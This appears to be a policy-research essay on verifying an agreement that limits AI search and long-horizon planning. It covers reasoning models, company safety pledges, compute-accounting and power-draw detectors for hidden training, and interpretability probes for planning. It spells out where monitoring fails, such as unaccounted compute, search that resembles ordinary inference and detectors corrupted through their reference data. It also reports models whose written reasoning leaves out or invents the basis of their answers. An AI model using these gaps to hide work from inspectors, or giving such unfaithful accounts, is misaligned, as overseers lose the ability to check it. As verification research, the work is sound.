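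R1 doesn't use explicit search. When it proposes two methods in its written reasoning, works out where each leads and continues with the better one, it is planning in a way it learned from training, partly in writing. When it goes straight from the question to the answer, it may not be planning at all. Whether R1 is planning therefore depends on what it does on a particular task. In a mathematics exam, it also has to plan only as far as the answer, so even when it clearly compares methods, it is far from the long-horizon planners that Cohen and colleagues want to ban.

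Reading a model's reasoning will not always show how it reached a decision. Anthropic warned that models very often base decisions on factors they leave out of their reasoning.

R1 also benefits from explicit search on top of its reasoning. A majority vote raised its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 answers was correct for 90% of the problems. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, gained only about four points from a vote among 64 answers. According to DeepSeek, separate samples cannot build on one another, so a weak model mostly repeats its mistakes. The value of adding search therefore depends heavily on the model, and the companies with the best reasoning models had the most to gain.

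### What the companies had promised

OpenAI tested o1 under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went further by committing the company not to train or deploy a model without appropriate safeguards. Before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials on tasks related to weapons of mass destruction. Some participants with access to the model made more progress than they could have with the internet alone, but every attempt contained critical failures. Anthropic concluded that its existing safeguards were enough.

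Google had accepted voluntary commitments connected with the international AI safety summits. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, quotes two of them, which were to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in the assessment. As the companies and PauseAI describe them, the commitments concerned dangerous abilities, testing and safeguards. None of them limited search or inference-time compute, so a company could use either without violating them.

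Google had trouble keeping even the commitments it had already made. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's limitations and safety tests. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model and that a report was coming. A week later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) found that Google had still published nothing, and that OpenAI had published its safety report on Deep Research weeks after releasing the product. PauseAI concluded that Google had effectively ignored its commitments. That may be too strong for the commitment to test, since Google said it had done the tests. But without a report nobody outside Google could check, which matters for any agreement that relies on companies to report on themselves.

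Few of the people who found o1 worrying asked for a halt. Some of the worry came from reports of stray Chinese and Sanskrit in o1's reasoning, which suggested that training might make such reasoning harder for people to read. Irpan thought that a system built mainly by imitation would be 5 to 50 times more likely to be aligned than an equally capable one built mainly by reinforcement learning (RL) and search. Irpan nevertheless called RL and search "necessary tools", and asked colleagues to consider whether their work would make alignment harder. One commenter on an online forum did call for a global stop to frontier AI development in response to o1. People in policy circles focused on investment. Friedland (2024), in a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected heavy spending on running models in addition to the heavy spending on training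 them.

The clearest delay came from Google. In May 2025 it announced Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that considers several hypotheses before responding. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, the mode generates, evaluates and combines many ideas in parallel, and Google used reinforcement learning to train the model to use them well. This is closer to search as defined here than one long chain of reasoning is. Google said in its announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, that it was "taking extra time" for safety evaluations and expert advice, and would give the mode to trusted testers first. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, so the wait lasted a little over two months. Google kept selling the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro in the meantime, which reduced the revenue it lost by waiting.

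### Did restraint fail?

One can read these events as a failure of restraint under competition. Five companies adopted the new methods within six months, including Anthropic, which had promised not to train a model without adequate safeguards. No leading developer gave up the methods because of the danger. Google and OpenAI were also late with safety reports, though delivering them on time would have been a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product.

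On the other reading, the episode is weak evidence about whether developers would show restraint, because nobody had offered the companies an agreement. Cohen and colleagues had published their proposal earlier in 2024, but it was addressed to governments and concerned far more capable systems. No company had promised to avoid run-time search, and none could expect its competitors to avoid it in return. OpenAI and Anthropic had also tested their models and judged them safe enough to release.

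Under the payoff model, a company would have adopted search if it saw no danger, but also if it feared a catastrophe and, without an agreement, had no reason to trust its rivals to hold back. The adoption of search therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. Telling them apart would require seeing how companies responded to a serious offer of mutual restraint, and no company received such an offer.

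The second reading is therefore the better guide to whether an agreement would hold, though the first correctly describes what happens without one. A few worried researchers and some general safety policies did little to slow the spread of reasoning models, and a planner that companies considered equally harmless would probably spread just as quickly.

The speed of the followers supports the earlier point that a cheater's lead could be short, at least with a known method. It also makes a method hard to withdraw once it is out. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and its licence allows anyone to train new models on R1's outputs, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explains. DeepSeek's researchers did this themselves with 800,000 examples. An Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME after learning from R1, compared with 47.0% when it was trained by large-scale reinforcement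 learning instead. From January 2025, companies negotiating an agreement would have had to account for developers outside it who could download a reasoning model and copy its skills.

### Toby Ord on rules that count computation

In February 2025, a few weeks after R1's release, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in an essay for Forethought how these methods would affect AI regulation. His rule of thumb for trading run-time computation against training computation already implied that a model well under a training threshold could perform like one above it. R1, for example, matched o1 on the AIME with training computation well below the EU's threshold. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND estimate gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Reinforcement learning on the scale DeepSeek describes would add only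 a few per cent.

Existing thresholds identify dangerous trained models. Adding run-time computation would create a new problem, because the threshold would then depend on how each customer used the model. Ord suggested that regulators might instead cover every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus those above a lower figure such as 10^24 if their developers had trained them to benefit from long reasoning. This rule would cover R1. But regulators would have to decide what kinds of training count, and Ord thought the rule would lose much of the clarity that makes thresholds attractive.

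Some of the other effects he described would make cheating harder. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The first systems to match human workers might then cost more than the workers do, which would give researchers time to study them before they spread. Anyone who stole a model would also have to pay to run it. But a user can concentrate spending on a few important tasks, and run-time work does not have to happen in one large data centre, so a signatory that wanted secret advice on a single decision could afford a lot of search.

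Ord separately considered using run-time computation in training, where a company could repeatedly distil a model's long reasoning into its successor, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero's search. He did not know whether this would work well for language models, but if it did, a company could greatly improve its best model without releasing anything. On his reading, the EU's threshold would count the computation but require oversight only when the company deployed the model. He therefore recommended that companies disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones. As written, the draft clause above closes this gap because it covers building a planner as well as running it.

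### Run-time methods by late 2026

Tree search has returned to the training of reasoning models since DeepSeek set it aside. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes using it during reinforcement learning to find useful lines of reasoning. The paper reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 62.95% on mathematical benchmarks, a record for that size at the time, and that the method needed 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours.

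Explicit search has also become available to anyone with enough chips. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined large-scale sampling with a method for grouping programs by their behaviour and ranking them. Their procedure resembles the one OpenAI built for the 2024 contest. They reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI's specially trained system had finished in the 49th percentile under contest rules in 2024.

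By September 2026, developers of contest systems were using learned reasoning and run-time methods together. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic reasoning and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on running their programs. At run time, a procedure called GenCorrect repeatedly refines their answers. An inspector could establish that a developer had switched GenCorrect off, but the model would still reason the way it learned to in training.

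## Checking from outside: chips, power and declared workloads

To see whether a developer has switched off a program like GenCorrect, an inspector has to read the developer's code. Developers will resist this, because anyone who can read the code can copy it. Researchers have therefore studied checks that inspectors could make from outside, by counting chips, metering electricity and comparing both with what a data centre's operator declares. They designed most of these checks for agreements that limit the training of large models, and limits on search are much harder to check this way.

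### The inspection procedure

Inspectors would start by locating the AI chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that needs no new technology. Owners register their chips, inspectors visit and count a sample, and cameras show whether anyone moves them. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could also verify a chip's rough location by having servers around the world send it signals, because the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions of this technique were at least two years away.

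Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers should do better. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 1,000 chips could go unnoticed, and at 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, it would reach the draft clause's threshold of 10^24 operations in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations come to need less computation, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail.

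The operator of each known site would then declare what its chips run. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm that the declared work happened as described and obeys the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. For the second check, they can use compute accounting, adding up the confirmed work and comparing it with what the chips could have done in the time. If a violation needs more chip-hours than are left over, it did not happen at that site.

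Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The others are whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The proposals cover the use of thousands of chips for several months, but the earlier example of a search among 1,000 answers needed eight chips for about four minutes.

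When a check fails, inspectors have to find out why. They might repeat the declared work, visit the site, interview staff or ask the operator to explain. Many alarms will have innocent causes, such as a faulty machine or a job that somebody forgot to declare, so the number of inspectors an agreement needs depends largely on the rate of false alarms.

### Tools for checking a declaration

The most direct check is to run some of the declared work again. The operator sends the model, inputs and settings to a data centre that both sides trust. The data centre repeats a random sample of the jobs and reports only whether the results match. Nobody has yet built a data centre that rival states would trust with their best models. Re-running can also miss search. If a company generates 1,000 chatbot answers, picks one and declares only that one, a re-run may reproduce it perfectly. To catch this, inspectors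 would have to find the computation that went into the other 999, or control the random numbers that the model uses.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would stop operators from rewriting their records. It would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short number that changes if the data change, so inspectors can hold the hashes while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors would ask for the data behind a random sample of hashes.

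If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the total amount of traffic. If only one record in a million is false, the same chance requires 3.2 million checks. The device also wouldn't record anything that stays inside the data centre, which is where a search program generates and discards its candidates.

Electricity meters could help with compute accounting, since every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies, so one reading fits many amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* With a perfect meter and a confirmed number format, an inspector could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because chips work faster in some number formats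 than in others. Re-running the declared work would lower the figure to 0.34, and further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip would lower it to 0.059. Both reductions require inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready for use.

Even the lowest bound leaves enough computation unaccounted for to run many searches. A cluster of 100,000 chips at the speed assumed above performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. If the same bound held for the cluster, the 5.9% that inspectors could not account for would be enough for about 250,000 searches a day, each among 1,000 answers.

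Scher and Thiergart see more promise in slowing the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data, whereas a group of perhaps 128 can answer customers' questions by itself. Slow connections between groups would make large training runs impractical until developers find ways to train with less communication. Inspectors could check the limits without reading any code. The limits would not hinder search, because they are designed to allow inference (the running of trained models).

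Hardware that monitors AI chips could reveal much more. In one design, called a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor sits beside each chip in a tamper-proof case. It could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the operator's declaration, or block unapproved jobs. In principle it could also count how many answers a model generates for each request. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version that could be fitted to existing chips would take less than two years to design and test. Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not built in a secret weakness.

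### Recognising training by its electrical current

When a model trains, the chips process a batch of text, work out how to change each weight, and then update the weights. Inference involves only the first step. The extra steps in training change how a chip draws power, and three experiments in 2026 tested whether software could detect the difference.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use, to distinguish training from other work. Their classifier, which learned from labelled examples, was 98.2% accurate across nine types of GPU and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. It detected between 43% and 87% of the hardest kinds of disguised training when its examples had not included that kind. An operator who controls the software could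 also falsify the readings, so inspectors could rely on them only if the hardware prevented tampering.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around a GPU's power cables. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. It detected 48% to 88% of the hardest disguised training, or at least 98% with an extra rule for detecting when the weights change. The method requires physical access to every GPU, and they tested it on only one.

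A classifier that learns from examples of training may miss kinds of training that weren't among them. In November, following a suggestion by Scher and Thiergart, Kimpson (2026) tried a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*).

Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, either open or disguised in one of five ways. All the AI jobs used a language model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Software split the recordings into five-second windows, scored how much each differed from permitted work, and flagged those that scored above a threshold. Kimpson set the threshold using separate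 recordings of permitted work.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a day of recordings. A new window started every second, and an alarm came on whenever the detector flagged three windows out of five. The recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted work, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, although in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began.

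The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time, and the alarm came while it was idle. There were no false alarms during the 29 minutes of text generation, but the test was so short that the true rate during generation could be as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. An alarm means only that the work did not look like the declared work. When the GPU ran undeclared jobs that had nothing to do with AI, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time.

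The detector's accuracy depends on its reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, so any inspector would have noticed the mistake. Including some training in the reference was more dangerous. The detector then missed hidden training but still raised no alarm on permitted work, so from outside it seemed to be working.

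Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and occasionally test the detector with work they know is forbidden. They would need to choose the test carefully, because one corrupted detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing every window of a disguised run.

### Eleven thousand alarms an hour

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single GPU. At the same rate, monitors on 100,000 GPUs would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. If each took ten minutes to investigate, about 1,900 inspectors would be needed on duty day and night. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one alarm. At the upper limit for text generation, 6.3 false alarms per GPU an hour, the total would be 630,000 an hour.

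A higher threshold would reduce the number of false alarms, but Kimpson's results leave little room to raise it. The threshold was 0.629, and the least conspicuous disguised run had scores as low as 0.658. Some permitted windows scored up to 0.68, though only at the start of a job. For 100,000 GPUs to produce only ten false alarms a day, each GPU would have to average one every 240,000 hours, a rate about 27,000 times lower than the one measured. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take 720,000 GPU-hours of permitted work without an alarm, or a month on 1,000 GPUs.

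Combining the monitors looks more promising, because a large training run uses many GPUs at once. Suppose the GPUs are in servers of eight, each false alarm lasts ten seconds, and alarms occur independently. Across all 100,000 GPUs, false alarms from two GPUs in the same server would overlap about 25 times an hour, and from three only about once every two days. Inspectors could investigate the overlapping alarms and ignore isolated ones. The real numbers would be higher, since a software update or a hot afternoon could set off many monitors at once.

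Inspectors could also put a single power meter on the whole site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a large training run, the chips alternate in step between calculation and communication about once a second, and the method tracks that rhythm as it drifts. In the simulation, it caught at least 87% of the hardest disguised runs within a day, with false alarms on about 0.1% of days without a large training run. At that rate, a thousand sites without a large training run would raise about one false alarm a day.

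These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and the method may do worse at a real one. It also identifies training only by a regular rhythm, so a large batch of lawful inference could trigger it. Pooling has a more basic drawback for an agreement about search, because it works by ignoring small jobs and would miss a search running on eight chips among 100,000.

### Search looks like ordinary inference

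In the three GPU experiments and the simulation of a site-wide meter, the hidden work was training, but running a search is a form of inference. When a program chooses the best of 1,000 answers, the GPUs process a prompt and generate text, much as they do when 1,000 customers each ask a question. If another language model grades the answers, the GPUs also process those answers and generate scores. Kimpson's detector treats processing input and generating text as permitted work, so it might well accept such a search, but none of these studies tested this. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings of inference covered only the processing of prompts, not text generation.

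The nearest result comes from a system called WAVE, which identified families of inference jobs with 87% to 93% accuracy, according to Rahman and Tajdari. It used detailed counters inside the chip, and collecting that data made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long. Recognising a family of inference jobs is also easier than working out whether a program is comparing several answers from the same model.

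Search might still leave traces. If a program requests 1,000 answers to one prompt, the GPUs can read the prompt once and reuse the result, so they spend unusually little time reading for the amount of text they generate. But a one-line request for a long report produces a similar pattern. Repeated calls to a grader would make the chips alternate between generating text and reading it, but so would a safety filter that checks every answer before the customer sees it.

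The amount of computation behind each answer is a better clue. In the earlier example, one answer took about 8 × 10^14 operations, and the best of 1,000 took 1,000 times as many. Inspectors could estimate a site's total computation and divide it by the number of answers that leave through a device like Cankaya and colleagues'. If a company searched among 1,000 candidates for one request in 100, its average computation per answer would be about 11 times as high. If it did so for one request in 100,000, the average would rise by 1%, far too little for a power meter to show. Reasoning models also make the comparison harder, because they may write 20,000 tokens before giving a short reply. The method might therefore detect a company that had built heavy search into its main product, but not one that occasionally used search to plan its own strategy.

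Researchers could test these clues fairly cheaply by running the same model at the same load with and without a grader. But even a perfect search detector would not be enough to enforce the draft clause, because whether a search is legal depends partly on what the grader evaluates. A grader that checks programs could leave almost the same electrical traces as one that predicts profits ten years ahead.

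Inspectors would need much more access to find out what a grader looks for. Scher and Thiergart explain that verifying how people use a model requires inspectors to know about every running copy and make sure the same oversight applies to each. They think the most promising way is to keep the trained model in a few closely monitored data centres. Software there could screen requests and answers, or a trusted data centre could re-run a sample of jobs with the grader included. None of this would work for a model like R1, which anyone can download and run elsewhere.

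### What each rule would require

The table returns to the seven rules compared earlier, starting with the easiest to check.

| Rule forbids | What outside checks could show | What else inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^25 operations | Most large runs at known sites | Re-runs of declared training |
| More than 1,000 actions without a person | How much traffic leaves the site | The commands themselves, and evidence of when a person stepped in |
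| More than 10^17 operations per request | A rough average for the site | Records of each request, or hardware that reports on itself |
| Reinforcement learning on long-delayed rewards | That training took place | The reward code and training logs |
| Completing half of day-long tasks | Nothing useful | Tests, and proof that the tested model is the one in use |
| Programs that score and select plans | Perhaps heavy, routine search | The code |
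| Algorithms designed to plan over a long horizon | Nothing useful | The graders, design documents and interviews with staff |

A limit on training is the easiest rule to check, but it doesn't cover search at run time. The rule closest to Cohen and colleagues' concern depends on what developers intended. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and interviews, neither of which requires new technology, could help with loosely worded commitments like this one. But adding search takes only a small team, which may include nobody willing to talk.

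Under the draft clause, outside checks could help inspectors list the models large enough to be covered, provided the inspectors had found the sites that trained them. The checks could not show whether anyone was using one of those models to choose plans by their results more than 30 days ahead. If a separate program made the choice, inspectors with enough access could read its code and its grader. If the network had learned in training to choose plans this way, they would have to examine the network itself.

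## Checking from inside: whether a trained model plans

Suppose a developer gives inspectors its trained model and the chips to run it. The model has billions of weights, and nothing marks which ones, if any, it uses for planning. But inspectors can record its activations, which are the numbers it computes between reading an input and producing an output. Researchers have found traces of future actions in such activations.

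The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations what the system will do later. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the future, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although the task needs no plan.

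Inspectors therefore also have to alter the activations and watch how the system's behavior changes. If the activations contain a plan to go left, overwriting it with a plan to go right should send the system right and change the steps that lead there.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used both methods on the network inside Leela Chess Zero, with its search program switched off, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it unusually easy to examine. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They counted each side's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's second.

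For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board while copying in the activations for one square from the changed board. Doing this for the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the change to the board, the most sensitive had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict the third move from Leela's activations with 92% accuracy.

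*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker traces of the fifth and seventh moves, with the seventh close to the limit. The network also processed alternative lines of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the other.

These experiments show that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, which the researchers selected because they seemed to require it. They don't show that it always looks ahead or acts on what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers found the winning move but it output a different one. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers favoured safer-looking moves. Weakening that preference recovered the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. An inspector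 therefore could not assume that a system would carry out a plan found inside it, or rule out a plan because its behaviour was harmless.

Leela's network also learned from games played with tree search, so its look-ahead may have been distilled from that search. A system trained without search would better test whether planning can arise by itself.

### A Sokoban player that learned to plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied such a system in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with no built-in search program or model of the game. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers said the agent would count as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and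 if those plans influenced its actions.

The researchers trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They took the correct answers from the rest of each game. The probe had only 160 parameters, so it was unlikely to be solving the puzzles itself, and similar probes given only the board did much worse. Drawn as arrows, the probe's predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the agent dropped a blocked route for a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate.

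The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's activations to favour the long one. In levels where the agent had a choice of route, altering its third layer led it to take the long one and solve the puzzle 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In levels where the choice was how to push a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

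This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker because it comes from selected examples. This is still the clearest case of a network learning something close to search-based planning without anyone building it in, though only in a game on an eight-by-eight grid.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models are harder to examine because their activations do not correspond to squares on a board. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an auxiliary network to translate the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

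Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, as expected if the model was writing towards a chosen ending. In another test, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

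The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, they could not tell whether Haiku had no plan or their tool lacked a feature for the planned word.

### Two criteria for planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this kind of experiment into a general test. A feature counts as evidence of planning for a later word only if it meets two criteria:

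- **Future-token encoding:** the later word is among those the feature most strongly promotes.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature at an earlier point changes the next word, changes at least one word between there and the later word, and removes the later word from the text.

If a feature promotes the later word but affects it only just before the model writes it, the researchers call this improvisation.

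Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last step, when cues about sound and meaning seem to have combined to select the word. Haiku and Gemma both produced a good rhyme, so a reader could not have told from the poems that Haiku had planned its rhyme and Gemma had apparently improvised.

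The researchers also examined 60 short programming tasks that Gemma had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unlabeled. In one task, Gemma had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active before Gemma wrote the comma that introduces the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed this feature, Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. They found no clear rule for when Gemma plans, as it switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even from one word to the next.

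An earlier version of Gemma, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. It sometimes planned towards the wrong word or towards two words at once. The later training seems to have improved the model's choice of plan rather than created its ability to plan.

The researchers labelled some cases "can't say". If the later word already appears in the prompt, the feature may only be tracking that earlier appearance. If suppressing a feature makes the model write nonsense, the researchers may have damaged the model instead of removing a plan. Both problems arose in a program for calculating tetrahedral numbers. Gemma was clearly planning when it opened the formula's bracket. At another point, however, the suspected target was a bracket already in the prompt, and suppressing the feature made Gemma write "the" over and over.

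### Larger models and conflicting verdicts

Later studies reach different conclusions about how common such planning is, partly because they test for different things. Hanna and Ameisen had Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" correctly, a model must already have selected "accountant". Only the largest did this reliably, and suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, the larger models often carried the rhyme forward but showed little sign of shaping the rest of the line to fit it.

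Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a broader conclusion in *What's the plan?*. They found planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included models from the Gemma 2 family. They took the average difference in activations between lines with two different rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added it to the model's activations at the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. A model that carries forward only a sound and chooses the word later could pass this test and still fail Nainani and colleagues' test, which looks for a particular word.

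Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, probes found information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But replacing the activations there to change the rhyme worked 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% of the time in the other 13 models. Those 13 attended to the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme. An inspector who relied on probes would have wrongly reported a plan at the line break in two of the three largest models.

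### From a few words to a few weeks

All these language models were choosing a word in the line or program they were already writing. Haiku picked its rhyme about six tokens early, or roughly a tenth of a second at 50 tokens a second. A model writing continuously at that speed would produce about 130 million tokens in the 30 days the draft clause allows.

To choose a rhyme, a model needs a target and some words that lead to it, all of which it writes itself. A plan for a month of business decisions is longer, and it also requires the model to compare several courses of action, predict how customers and rivals will respond, and revise the plan when they do something unexpected. Nainani and colleagues' criteria do not require any comparison of outcomes, so a rhyme can meet them. A plan to take over a market might not meet them, because no single future word stands for it. Hanna and Ameisen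 think researchers could trace hidden goals back from broader actions, such as making a particular suggestion, but note that little work has done so.

Bush and colleagues' definition is closer to what the agreement needs, because it requires a system to evaluate its plans. But their method depends on knowing what the agent eventually did. They trained their probe on 3,000 games, and collecting that many month-long runs one after another would take nearly 250 years. Inspectors could run many copies at once or simulate the month at high speed, but a capable system might recognise the simulation.

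Some evidence suggests that internal plans fade quickly. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that when a model generated random samples, traces of future tokens were much weaker the further ahead those tokens were. The traces grew stronger as the model produced more output, which suggests that a model may form a plan as it writes rather than start with one.

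### What inspectors could certify

A positive finding can be strong evidence that a model plans. Inspectors could certify that the network represents a particular future action in certain situations, and that altering this representation changes its behaviour in the way expected if it were planning. Other inspectors with the same model could repeat the experiment. To show a breach of the draft clause, inspectors would also have to establish that the plan depended on results more than 30 days ahead, which none of these experiments tested.

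Failing to find planning with these tools is only weak evidence that a model doesn't plan. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a failure to find problems would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 50% chance of being a long-horizon planner, and that an inspection detects such planning a quarter of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability only to 43%. Ten clean results would lower it to about 5% if each inspection had an independent chance of detecting the planning, but a tool with no feature for the plan would miss it all ten times.

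Testing every feature is also impractical. Nainani and colleagues calculate that checking every feature of Gemma-2-2B at every position in a 100-token text would take about 4.2 million tests, but the figures they give (26 layers, 16,000 features and 100 tokens) multiply to about 42 million. To reduce the number, they keep only the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position that best explain the next token and test them in groups of about 50, which leaves at most 600 groups. But they have to repeat this for each token the model writes, so an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would need up to 12 million tests, most of which require the model to write a new continuation. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) warns that such dense testing can require a prohibitive amount of computation even for models with a few billion parameters.

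A narrow investigation takes much less computing time. Jenner and colleagues ran all their chess experiments in about a day on one fast chip. Inspectors who already suspected a particular plan could therefore look for it, but searching a large model for every plan it might have would take too much computing time.

Inspectors would also need the weights, or at least permission to read and alter activations while the model runs. Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce the Haiku result because Anthropic has not released that model. Handing over the weights would create the security problem described earlier, but inspectors could instead work inside a data centre that both sides trust. They would still need an auxiliary network like the one used on Haiku, and few are publicly available for large models. If the developer supplied the network, the inspectors would have to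 check that it did not leave out the features that mattered.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading what a model writes before it answers takes far less work than examining its activations. Inspectors need the full text but not the weights, and OpenAI withheld that text from users of o1. If a model writes out three strategies, predicts the results of each over the next year and then carries out the best, inspectors have good evidence of long-horizon planning.

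The absence of such text proves much less. Anthropic notes limits to what anyone can learn just by talking to a model. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. But its activations showed one pathway estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. In a different example, the model worked backwards from a suggested answer to invent an intermediate step that would lead to it.

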